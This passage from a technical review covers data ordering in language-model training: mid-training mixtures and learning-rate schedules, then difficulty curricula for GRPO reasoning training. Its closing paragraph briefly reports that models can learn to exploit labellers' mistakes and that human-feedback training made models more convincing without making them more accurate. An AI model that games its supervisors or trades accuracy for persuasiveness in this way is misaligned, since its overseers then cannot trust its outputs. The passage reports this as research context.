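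The length of the stage varies. In Olmo 3, it takes up about 2% of the tokens. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.9-billion-parameter model whose learning rate fell over the last 400 billion of 2.8 trillion tokens, or 14%. During this phase, they raised the share of books, encyclopedias, academic papers and science text, which made up about a tenth of the mixture, and added some instruction data.

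Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, give a fuller account of a two-billion-parameter model that they trained for under $7,000 of computing. Their second phase takes up 69% of the run, so it is much longer than a typical mid-training stage, but the mixture changes in the usual direction:

| Type of data | First phase (439 billion tokens) | Second phase (938 billion new tokens) |
|---|---|---|
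| English text | 73.2% | 59.4% |
| Chinese text | 11.7% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics | 7.2% | 18.3% |
| Code | 7.9% | 11.5% |
| Instructions | 0% | 1.3% |

A recipe like this is weak evidence about the effect of order unless the developers also trained a comparison model. The learning rate and the data usually change together when mid-training begins, and lowering the learning rate improves a model by itself. When Li and colleagues tested learning-rate schedules on a small model, the loss dropped rapidly as soon as the rate began to fall. Scores can also jump for no known reason. The accuracy of their 1.9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, rose from about 26% to 33% within 200 billion tokens while the learning rate and data mixture stayed the same. If they had introduced better data at that point, the data would have looked like the cause.

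### Quality is not difficulty

Mid-training orders data by quality or value for a purpose, and neither is the same as difficulty. A common quality score, from the DCLM project, measures how closely a text resembles instruction answers and the top posts of the internet forum "Explain Like I'm Five". People go to that forum for simple explanations, so text with a high score may well be easier than average.

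The two orders can even be opposites. A curriculum based on perplexity puts garbled web pages last, while a quality ranking puts them first. The theoretical model in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents high-quality data as examples with less label noise. In the linear regression of Weinshall, Cohen and Amir, these are the easy examples, so saving them for the end would count as an anti-curriculum under that definition.

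Mid-training on mathematics and code may also make the data harder on average, but the recipes don't measure this. Experiments on mid-training therefore test whether the timing of valuable data matters, not whether easy examples should come before hard ones.

### How a falling learning rate wastes the best data

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text, either shuffled or sorted from low to high DCLM score. At a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a clearly lower loss on held-out text. Most of this advantage disappeared with the warmup-stable-decay schedule, and even more disappeared with cosine decay, which lowers the rate throughout the run. The benefit shrank as the decay lasted longer and the final rate was lower.

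The held-out text came from the highest-scoring documents, which favours a model that has just finished training on similar ones. This table shows average accuracy (%) on eight benchmarks, which are a more neutral test. In the last column, the final model is an average of the last six checkpoints (saved versions).

| Order of the text | Cosine decay | Warmup-stable-decay | Constant rate, averaged checkpoints |
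|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 49.13 | 50.56 | 49.94 |
| Low to high quality | 49.73 | 50.34 | 50.95 |

Sorting the data raised benchmark scores most at a constant learning rate, by 1.0 points. But it also raised them by 0.6 points under cosine decay, where it had improved loss the least, so the benchmarks support the explanation less well than the loss curves do. The best model trained on sorted data scored only 0.4 points higher than the best one trained on shuffled data.

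A small example shows why the learning rate matters. Suppose the model is a single number w that starts at 0, and each update moves it part of the way towards the value x of the current example:

w ← (1 − η)w + ηx

After ten updates, w is a weighted sum of the ten examples. Each example's weight is the learning rate at its update, multiplied by (1 − η) for every later update. Suppose two of the ten examples are high quality, and each example's value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the combined weight of the two high-quality examples in the final model and the resulting noise in w.

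| Learning rate | Good examples last | Shuffled, on average | Noise in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 throughout | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| falls evenly from 0.20 to 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Saving the good examples for last doubles their influence if the learning rate is constant, but cuts it by more than half if the rate falls. Developers still use a falling rate because it removes almost a third of the noise. In *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on 80 tokens per parameter with a learning rate that fell to zero did better than one trained on 200 with a rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak. Without any decay, a model trained on shuffled text would therefore need much more training to do as well.

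Averaging checkpoints also reduces noise. In the example with a constant learning rate, averaging w after the ninth and tenth updates leaves the good examples with a weight of 0.28 and lowers the noise slightly, to 0.31. Checkpoints in real runs are further apart, so averaging them can remove more noise. Luo and colleagues also prove that the loss of a two-parameter model trained on M examples shrinks roughly as M^(−2/3) when the data is sorted and training uses either averaging or a shorter learning rate decay. The loss does not shrink as M grows if the data is shuffled, or if it is sorted and the learning rate decays over the last tenth of training.

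They then imitated mid-training with 29 billion tokens of less filtered web text followed by 5 billion of better text. Sorting all the data by quality, keeping the learning rate constant and averaging checkpoints raised average accuracy from 47.5% to 48.7%. Accuracy was highest when they combined sorting and averaging with a moderate decay in the learning rate, to roughly a third of its peak. The gain over shuffling was 1.64% according to the paper's abstract and 1.68% according to its results section.

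Sorting only the final 5 billion tokens brought no benefit, so most of the gain depended on sorting the ordinary web text too. The best amount of decay also varied. On the less filtered text alone, averaging scored 47.1% with a constant learning rate and 46.4% with moderate decay. These differences are small, and the tables don't show how much the scores vary between repeated runs.

Luo and colleagues suggest that decay also hid the benefit of curricula in earlier studies, most of which used cosine schedules.

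### Which batches a model remembers

Bergsma and colleagues offer a way to find the best place for valuable data. After training, they run the finished model on every batch it trained on, in the original order, and plot the loss. This is the training re-evaluation curve:

re-evaluation loss at step t = L(batch t, final parameters)

All the batches come from the same mixture, so differences in their loss reflect when the model saw them, apart from random variation. The model has usually forgotten the early batches and does about as well on them as on new text. It has retained the most from the batches where the curve is lowest, and Bergsma and colleagues predicted that this point in training would be the best place for high-quality data.

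To test this, they trained ten models with 610 million parameters, each on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a code-rich mixture. The code mixture came in a different tenth of the run for each model. They measured the loss on new text from that mixture, and repeated the test for three learning rate schedules. With every schedule, the best place for the code was the tenth where the curve from an ordinary run was lowest.

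The clearest case was a schedule that cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The re-evaluation curve was lowest just before the cut, and models trained on the code at that point had the lowest loss. Loss on new text kept falling after the cut, so it could have been a misleading guide to when to introduce better data. When the learning rate instead fell steadily to zero, the curve turned upwards shortly before the end, so a small amount of good data might do best slightly before the final steps.

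Measuring the curve requires a complete training run, but its shape is predictable. In AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, the final parameters are a weighted sum of all the updates, much like w in the ten-update example. The weight c of each update follows the same rule, with η replaced by the learning rate times the weight decay. Early updates also lose some of their effect as the rest of the model changes around them. The predicted depth of the curve is therefore

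√c × tᵐ

where t is the fraction of training completed and m is a number fitted on small models. Take the ten-update example with the falling rate. The fourth update has the largest weight, but with m = 1 the predicted low point is at the eighth. After Bergsma and colleagues had fitted the formula on models with 111 million parameters, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.98 with the true shape for models of up to 3.3 billion.

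They use this theory to explain a puzzle in the Llama 3 report. Annealing on the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter model but did nothing for the 405-billion-parameter one. The larger model's learning rate fell from an already tiny 0.0000008 to zero over the last 40 million tokens. With 16 million tokens per batch, that is about three updates, so the model could hardly have retained anything from them. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by annealing the larger model for longer. The larger model may also have had less to learn from school maths questions.

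The theory correctly predicted a result in a different setting. Bergsma and colleagues started with a 3.9-billion-parameter model whose learning rate had fallen to zero after 900 billion tokens. They raised the rate again and trained the model on another 18 billion tokens, inserting 1.3 billion tokens rich in mathematics either halfway through this extra training or at the end. Inserting them halfway worked better at all three learning rates they tried, although at the highest rate the model ended up worse at mathematics than before the extra training.

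### Planning the data and the learning rate together

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) separates the two schedules more thoroughly, in over 250 runs. The main model, with 630 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens of web text and mathematics. The experiments kept the total amount of each fixed but varied when the mathematics appeared and how much web text was mixed with it. With 2.1 billion tokens of mathematics, for example, a run could end with 2.1 billion tokens of pure mathematics or with 4.2 billion tokens split evenly between mathematics and web text.

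The better data schedule depended on the learning rate. When the rate fell throughout the 21 billion tokens, starting earlier with a mixture gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving all the mathematics data for a pure final stage. When the rate stayed constant, the pure final stage did best among the two-stage plans. This reversal appeared with 10%, 25% and 48% mathematics, and also in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

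The paper's theory explains the reversal as a trade-off. Later maths updates help remove noise built up earlier in training, which favours saving maths for last. But when the learning rate falls, a maths example has more effect if it comes earlier. For a steadily falling rate, the best schedule in the theory starts with web text, then mixes in a rising share of maths, and ends with maths alone.

The next experiments kept each data schedule fixed and changed when the learning rate began to fall. In all 19 sweeps, the best tested decay covered only the last 10% to 40% of the period of training on mathematics. Both a constant rate and a decay that began at the start of that period did worse. For the 630-million-parameter model with a pure final stage of 2.1 billion tokens, the best decay covered the last 40%, so the rate would stay at its peak for about 1.3 billion tokens of mathematics and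 fall over the last 0.8 billion.

The results from these runs are losses on text like the mid-training data, not benchmark scores or tests of reasoning. In most runs with a constant or late-falling learning rate, a lower loss on mathematics came with a higher loss on web text.

Zhu and colleagues reach a related conclusion by changing the batch size. A larger batch averages out more noise but gives fewer updates from the same amount of text. If good data has a quarter of the noise variance of ordinary data, a batch a quarter of the size gives about the same noise per update and four times as many updates. In their theory, good data should come last if the batch size is constant, but its position makes no difference when noise is the main limit on learning and the batch size follows the best schedule.

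Researchers tested a schedule that cuts the batch size when mid-training begins and raises it again near the end. With this schedule, a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 108 billion tokens of mid-training data, had an average accuracy 1.7 points higher than with warmup-stable-decay and 3.0 points higher than with cosine decay. This supports the idea that models learn too little from their best data under the usual schedules. It doesn't test the order of the data, because only the training schedule changed.

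### Comparison runs in two model reports

Li and colleagues compared four ways to finish training, using either cosine decay or warmup-stable-decay and either keeping the data mixture unchanged or raising the share of curated data over the last 10% of the run. Warmup-stable-decay with curated data did best, with an average score of 38.1. With cosine decay, adding curated data slightly lowered the score. They suggest that a model needs time to adapt to new data and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this, which fits the other experiments.

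But the runs with more curated data at the end also contained more of it in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing. The added data can also matter far more than the schedule. In a separate pair of runs from the same checkpoint, making instruction data 7% of the last stage raised accuracy on MMLU from 43.8% to 51.2% and on GSM8K's school maths problems from 12.8% to 28.9%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, fell from 63.2% to 57.8%. Li and colleagues present these results as a warning that instruction data can inflate benchmark scores.

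The comparison in *Puro-2B* comes closer to testing the effect of order, because every version drew on the same data in the second phase. The Puro-2B team ranked the text within each source, mostly by scores that came with the datasets, and divided it into 376 blocks. Each block took an equal slice from every source, so quality rose during training while the mix of sources stayed nearly the same. This avoids moving entire sources to one end of the run, which happens when a whole corpus is sorted together.

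| Second phase | Average over 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Shuffled, falling learning rate | 55.99 |
| Sorted, falling learning rate | 57.17 |
| Sorted, constant rate near the end | 57.12 |
| Sorted, constant rate near the end, averaged checkpoints | 57.81 |

Sorting improved the score by 1.2 points even though the learning rate was falling. This is more consistent with the benchmark gain Luo and colleagues saw under cosine decay than with their view that decay removes most of the benefit. In both cases the learning rate fell gradually, so it was still moderate while the model trained on much of the better half of the data.

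The evidence for the constant rate and averaging is weaker. The team held the learning rate constant for only about the last 2% of the run, after it had already fallen to around 4% of its value at the start of the phase. They also tried holding it constant from an earlier point, but that run scored 56.8 after averaging, less than the sorted run with ordinary decay. Reporting the better of two attempts probably overstates the gain.

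The team acknowledges that sorting the text may also have put leaked benchmark questions near the end. The sorted model kept its advantage over the shuffled model after both had the same fine-tuning, which the team takes as a sign that leaked questions don't fully explain it. However, two of the three fine-tuning tests relied on GSM8K, which could also have leaked. The team shares several members with the 2025 study, so this isn't an independent replication.

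Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* that models with one and eight billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if their learning rate had stayed constant during pretraining. Comparing models only before fine-tuning may therefore undervalue schedules with little or no decay.

### What developers can conclude

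The published recipes show that a model can be competitive when selected data is saved for last. The controlled runs support introducing that data while the learning rate is still high and lowering the rate only near the end. This evidence comes from several teams and includes both theory and experiments, but most of it involves models with fewer than four billion parameters. In the runs that changed the order but kept the data the same, benchmark scores usually rose by one or two points. Li and colleagues gained more than that on MMLU by adding a small amount of instruction data, so the choice of data probably matters more than its timing.

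None of these experiments ranked the data by difficulty. A direct test would compare models trained on the same mid-training math examples, all of similar quality, in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order. Each order would need its own best learning rate schedule, since a schedule chosen for shuffled data could hide a real benefit from ordering.

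## Reinforcement learning of reasoning in language models

After mid-training, developers commonly improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning on maths, coding or logic problems whose answers a program can check. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this training in the same terms as reinforcement learning for games and robots, with each token as an action and a reward that usually comes only after the last token. A long solution can take thousands of tokens, which could make rewards as rare as in Montezuma's Revenge, but a pretrained model, unlike an untrained robot, already solves many problems some of the time. Most curricula for reasoning try to find those problems.

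### Why GRPO needs mixed results

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. An answer's advantage sets how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If m of G answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of √((G − m)/m) and each wrong one −√(m/(G − m)). With eight answers, this gives:

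| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A lone success gets a strong push. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group's results are all the same, and so wasted, is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | Wasted groups of 8 | Wasted groups of 16 |
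|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

A curriculum can reduce this waste by skipping problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. It can also use easier problems to raise the model's success rate, p, on hard ones. When p is small, the chance that a group of G sampled answers includes both correct and incorrect ones is roughly G times p, so practice that raises p from 0.1% to 1% makes a hard problem useful almost ten times as often.

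### Fixed stages and partial solutions

The simplest approach is to set the order before training. E2H Reasoner, cited by Li, Chen and Lu, arranges tasks from easy to hard. *Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model in three stages on optimisation problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Easy problems had 10 to 20 cities and hard ones 35 to 45. The model went through the stages three times, with new problems each time, to limit forgetting.

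They also scored each valid solution by how close it came to a good reference solution. Graded rewards are another way to avoid GRPO's problem, because eight valid routes of different lengths get different rewards. The trained 7-billion-parameter model found valid solutions to 93.1% of 1,000 test problems. This result is for the whole system, and the order of training examples may have contributed little to it.

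R3 applies the reverse curriculum to reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach creates easier problems by starting from later parts of a solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. Starting from the beginning, it succeeds in 2.8% of attempts, and 80% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. If the prompt includes the first seven steps, it succeeds in 34% of attempts, and only 3% of groups contain no success. Training can then move the starting point back toward the beginning, as Salimans and Chen did with their recorded game.

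This is easier with text than with robots, because a program can restart from any step by copying the earlier steps into the prompt. But someone has to supply a correct worked solution for each problem, whereas ordinary GRPO needs only the final answer. The model also practises continuing from correct opening steps that it might not write itself.

### Filtering by the current success rate

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested stricter filters on a 3-billion-parameter model. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the program kept sampling until 16 problems had passed the filter. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five maths tests.

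| Success rates kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| all | 26.3 |
| above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping only problems with success rates from 0.3 to 0.7 raised accuracy from 39.6% to 41.8%. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 12%, which is a 12-point gain over the model before any reinforcement learning. On the same test, filtering gained 4.8 points over plain GRPO.

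Some of these differences may be due to chance. Accuracy fell to 24.9% when Bae and colleagues removed only the problems that the model always failed, and to 24.2% when they removed only those it always solved. The model learns nothing from either kind of problem, so removing them shouldn't have lowered accuracy. The steady rise in accuracy as the filter narrows is better evidence than any single comparison.

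They also tested the effect of order. They filtered the problems once before training, using success rates from either a larger model or the starting model, and either sorted them from easy to hard or left them unsorted. Sorting lowered accuracy from 28.4% to 27.8% with the larger model's ratings and raised it from 26.3% to 26.7% with the starting model's. So the gains came from choosing problems by their current difficulty, and sorting them made no clear difference.

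The theory in the same paper gives less support to medium difficulty than it seems to. Bae and colleagues calculate how far the best policy lies from the current one when training penalises departures from the current policy with strength β:

distance = log(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p/β

They state that this distance is never less than p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is largest at p = 0.5. But that expression is only an approximation for large β. With p = 0.9 and β = 1, the distance is 0.035, below the stated bound of 0.045. With β = 0.1, the distance is 4.3 at p = 0.5 and 6.7 at p = 0.1, so the exact formula gives a larger value for the harder problem. The distance is still zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where GRPO also has no learning signal.

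Filtering also takes extra computation, because the model has to attempt the problems that the filter rejects. With the narrowest filter, the model passed plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates, and filtering also saved wall-clock time. But Bae and colleagues found that the narrowest filter could make training longer overall, because it needed many more attempts to fill each batch. Since 16 attempts give a noisy estimate of the success rate, a problem with a true rate of exactly 0.5 passes that filter only 55% of the time, compared with 92% for the filter that accepts rates from 0.3 to 0.7.

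DAPO's advantage over uniform sampling can reverse when rejected attempts are counted. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, gave DAPO and uniform sampling the same total of 256,000 attempts on a task about dice probabilities. DAPO reached 25.4% accuracy and uniform sampling 31.9%, although DAPO's results varied widely between runs.

Other methods adjust the choice of problems without discarding finished attempts. AdaRFT changes the difficulty of the training problems as the model improves. The self-evolving curriculum favours levels where recent answers had large advantages, positive or negative. The average size of the advantages in a group is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, so this method also favours success rates near 0.5. It reuses attempts already generated during training, so the measurement adds almost no computation. On the dice task, the self-evolving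 curriculum reached 33.3%, only slightly better than uniform sampling.

### Medium, moderately hard or hardest

Problems near p = 0.5 give the most reliable signal, but the model might learn more from harder ones. Li, Chen and Lu compared the two with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems from GSM8K. In their staged curriculum, the model moved to a harder range whenever its accuracy on a separate set of 128 problems stopped improving. The table shows averages over three random seeds.

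| Training | Problems used for updates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | all | 0.644 |
| Fixed order | all, sorted by initial success rate | 0.652 |
| Medium throughout | 3 to 5 of 8 attempts correct | 0.645 |
| Staged, up to moderately hard | finally 2 to 4 of 8 correct | 0.659 |
| Staged, pushed further | finally 1 to 3 of 8 correct | 0.641 |

The moderately hard stage beat the medium-only run with every seed, by an average of about 19 of the 1,319 test questions. If anything, the comparison favoured the other methods, because Li, Chen and Lu reported the best test score each of those runs ever reached but chose the staged checkpoint without looking at test scores. But the staged runs also started with easier problems, so their advantage over medium-only training could have come from that start as well as from the moderately hard stage.

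Pushing further lowered accuracy within 100 updates for all three seeds. Some medium-only runs lost as much accuracy after peaking, so the drop in any one run could be chance. But accuracy also fell on the separate problems, which makes a real decline more likely.

Surprisingly, the fixed order beat both plain GRPO and medium-only training with every seed, even though its difficulty scores went out of date. Late in training, one block contained 500 problems that the original model had solved 40% of the time, but the current model solved them 56% of the time.

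Ranking the problems took a lot of computation, though. Li, Chen and Lu measured the initial success rates with 32 attempts at each of 7,473 problems, or about 239,000 attempts. If plain GRPO used eight attempts per problem, its entire training run took about 60,000, a quarter as many.

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* argues for training on the hardest problems. Pikus and colleagues ranked GSM8K problems by success rate over five attempts, then trained models on a tenth of the problems for the same number of updates. The table shows gains in percentage points.

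| Model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

The abstract reports a maximum gain of 47%, but the largest gain in the results is about 40 points. Training on the hardest problems worked best every time, though random selection came within about a point of it for two of the models.

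This happened because the hardest problems kept giving mixed results for longer. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of updates on the hardest problems had a mixed group, compared with 4% on the easiest. These models could solve many of the "hardest" school problems after some practice, so the result doesn't conflict with Li, Chen and Lu's finding that training can become too hard. If the hardest tenth had been olympiad problems far beyond the models, nearly every group might have failed.

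Other evidence in the paper is weaker. In a second task, tracking shuffled objects, the hardest tenth contained only 12 problems. The paper also reports that only the models trained on the hardest problems improved on AIME, but they improved only from five to six of 15 questions. Pikus and colleagues recommend the method to people who can afford to label only some of their problems, even though measuring success rates requires correct answers to all of them.

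A different question is what happens to easier skills while a model trains on harder problems. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* addresses it with supervised fine-tuning, so GRPO's need for mixed results plays no part. It compared an easy-to-hard curriculum, random order, and a mixture in which half of each stage followed the curriculum and half was random:

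| Task | Curriculum | Mixture | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.205 | 0.190 | 0.164 |
| Synthetic maths | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.353 |
| Code | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.607 |

Each schedule came first on one test, which is consistent with the null result of *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. The maths and code tests had only 200 problems each, so the best schedule's lead on each amounts to five to seven problems.

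The proposed explanation is relative transfer. If training on easy problems has the gradient g and training on hard problems has the gradient h, then

relative transfer to easy problems = (g · h) / (g · g)

With g = (2, 0) and h = (1, 3), this ratio is 2/4 = 0.5, so a small step on hard problems improves the easy ones half as much as a step on the easy ones would. A value of 1 means the model can stop training on easy problems without losing anything, and a negative value means training on hard problems makes it worse at easy ones. The pure curriculum won only in Sudoku, where transfer from hard to easy was strong. A schedule that measured transfer every 25 steps and brought back problems that needed more practice did best on all three tasks, with scores of 0.231, 0.428 and 0.619.

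### New problems at the edge of ability

Every method so far chooses from a fixed collection of problems, and a model that improves enough will solve nearly all the useful ones. Faro and colleagues avoid this with programs that generate new problems and a way to check the answers. Each program has settings that control the problems. For the dice task, these are the number of dice and the number of faces. Each combination of settings is called a level.

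Their method chooses levels by regret, an idea from environment design. For a problem with s correct answers in n attempts,

regret = 1 − s/n if s is at least 1, and 0 if s is 0

The method treats a single success as evidence that the model could always succeed, so that success replaces PAIRED's antagonist and no second agent is needed. With eight attempts at a problem, regret is 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four and 0 for eight. A level's regret is the average regret of its recent problems.

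This favours harder problems than learnability does. If every problem in a level has success rate p, its expected regret with eight attempts is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p

which is largest at p ≈ 0.26. With 16 attempts, the peak moves to about 0.17. The preferred difficulty therefore depends on how many attempts the model gets, because more attempts make it easier to tell a hard problem from an impossible one. The peak for eight attempts falls at the hard end of the range that worked best for Li, Chen and Lu.

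The method keeps a list of levels and samples those with high regret most often. It also tries random levels and, like ACCEL, makes small changes to levels already on the list. This table shows accuracy (%) on levels that the models had not trained on:

| Task | Updates | Best competing method | Frontier learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 500 | 33.3 | 71.8 |
| Largest island in a grid | 500 | 52.0 | 73.7 |
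| Countdown (reach a target number) | 200 | 44.7 | 50.9 |
| Sokoban (push boxes into place) | 200 | 41.1 | 45.2 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 200 | 31.0 | 34.7 |

On the dice task, frontier learning eventually solved 73% of the hard levels. The other methods stopped improving after 100 to 200 updates, and none reached 6% on those levels.

Faro and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the small changes to levels, accuracy on the dice task fell to 33.5%, no better than the competing methods. Small changes without regret or random levels gave 47.1%, and adding regret raised this to 62.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from creating new levels close to ones that were already useful. Freshly generated levels from across the whole range gave only 23.4%, so an unlimited supply of problems doesn't help unless they are near the model's current ability.

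These tests measure performance on the same kind of problem the model trained on, not reasoning in general. The method also needs a program that can generate problems and check answers at every level of difficulty. Such programs exist for dice and number puzzles, but not for most research questions.

### Faster learning or a better final model

A method that avoids wasted groups should speed up training almost by definition, at least when speed is measured only by the number of updates. It doesn't necessarily produce a better final model, and the experiments vary in how much evidence they provide on whether it does.

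| Experiment | What the runs had in common | Cost of extra attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues | updates per run | included in a separate comparison by clock time |
| Li, Chen and Lu | starting model and dataset | discarded attempts not reported |
| *Hard Examples Are All You Need* | updates and attempts per problem | scoring the full dataset not included |
| Faro and colleagues, dice task | total attempts, in the comparison with DAPO | included |

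The dice result is the clearest gain in final performance, because the other runs had levelled off long before the end. The comparison also uses equal numbers of attempts, since the method calculates regret from attempts that training makes anyway. Compute may still differ, because harder problems may need longer answers.

Li, Chen and Lu's staged runs reached higher accuracy than plain GRPO reached at any point in a run with about ten times as many updates. This suggests a small gain in final accuracy, but staging did not necessarily reduce the amount of computation. Only 18% of the problems they tracked had medium success rates at the start of plain training, and 11% at the end. If the medium filter accepted similar shares, 700 updates at one problem each would have required attempts at about 4,000 to 6,500 problems. Plain GRPO used 7,473, so most of the apparent tenfold reduction would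 disappear.

### Whether a curriculum extends what a model can solve

A model that becomes more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally is different from one that solves problems it could never solve before. Researchers try to tell them apart with pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 92%. Raising the success rate to 50% greatly improves pass@1 but barely changes pass@256. A widely discussed study of the limits of reinforcement learning found this pattern, with training raising pass@1 while pass@k for large k stayed the same or fell.

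*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with evidence from individual tokens. Reinforcement learning changed the model's choice at only 1% to 3% of token positions, and the new choice was always among the original model's top five. A method that targets such positions and uses much less compute matched full reinforcement learning after training on tens of problems.

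Small changes to individual tokens can add up to a solution that the original model would never find in practice. If training changes 2% of the tokens in a 1,000-token solution, and the original model gave each of those 20 new tokens a probability of 10%, it would choose all 20 about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

Cai and colleagues argue that a curriculum can extend the range of problems a model can solve. They first sort about 1,950 training problems by the attempt on which the model first succeeds, averaged over three sets of 256 attempts:

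| Range | First correct answer |
|---|---|
| Easy | attempt 1 |
| Medium | attempts 2 to 8 |
| Hard | attempts 9 to 32 |
| Frontier | attempts 33 to 256 |
| Beyond | none in 256 attempts |

They then fine-tune the model on 20 to 43 solutions that a teacher model wrote for Frontier and Beyond problems, and run GRPO on chosen ranges. They repeat the whole process three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three maths tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had not solved in 256 attempts, but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

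The teacher's solutions are the main reason to doubt that the curriculum caused the gain. Each model learned from 60 to 103 of them in total, all for problems it found hardest. The ordinary runs had none, and no run combined the teacher's solutions with GRPO on randomly chosen problems. The gain may therefore have come from new information in the solutions rather than from the choice or order of the problems.

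The schedules also weren't consistently easy to hard. One model trained only on Beyond problems in the first round, added Frontier problems in the second and used every range in the third, which is closer to an anti-curriculum. Another trained on the same ranges in all three rounds, and for that model ordinary reinforcement learning had a higher pass@256 on two of the three tests.

A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. With a success rate of 0.5%, it would fail all 256 attempts 28% of the time, so training may have only slightly raised the success rate on some of the newly solved problems. Pass@256 also counts a correct answer as a success even if the reasoning is wrong. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time.

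Some of the scores are hard to explain. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt before this training, although the much smaller model that DeepScaleR started from had scored 28.8% on AIME. A tight limit on answer length could be the reason. If so, the model may have solved some of the new problems by learning to finish in time. Some results are also inconsistent. For one model, the main table gives a pass@1 of 63.9% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but a more detailed table gives 46.1% and lists 63.9% as the score for two attempts. For another, the reported number of unsolved problems is 86, but the pass@256 scores imply 53.

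Finding the difficulty ranges takes up to 768 attempts per problem in each round, or about 1.5 million in total, though far fewer if sampling stops at the first success. A fairer test would give ordinary GRPO the same teacher solutions and total compute, and set the length limit high enough for every model to finish its answers. Any remaining gain in pass@256 would be evidence that the curriculum itself helps.

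## Training on easy problems alone compared with easy-to-hard curricula

Every reasoning curriculum described so far ended on problems with known answers. Easy-only training stops earlier, using correct answers only for problems that people can check and relying on the model to generalize to harder ones.

### What each method needs

| Training method | Needed for easy problems | Needed for hard problems |
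|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling of all levels | answers or a checker | answers or a checker |
| Easy-to-hard curriculum | answers or a checker | answers or a checker, mostly late in training |
| Easy-only training | answers or a checker | nothing |
| Easy labels with unlabelled hard problems | answers or a checker | the questions alone |

Hard supervision means correct labels, or a reliable checker, for hard problems. A verifiable reward counts as hard supervision even if nobody writes out a solution, because it still indicates which of the model's attempts were right. A program needs the correct number to mark an olympiad answer, but only the rules to mark a Sudoku.

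An experiment that trains only on easy problems can also use supervision from hard ones indirectly, if someone ranks the hard problems by success rate or picks the checkpoint that scores best on them.

These distinctions matter most for tasks that people can't mark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways to train AI agents to do research whose quality people can't reliably judge. One is to break the work into parts that people can supervise. The other is to train on related tasks that are easier to supervise and hope that the skill transfers. Training on bad labels for the hard tasks is a poor substitute, because models can learn to exploit the labellers' mistakes. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) cites work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing without making them more accurate.

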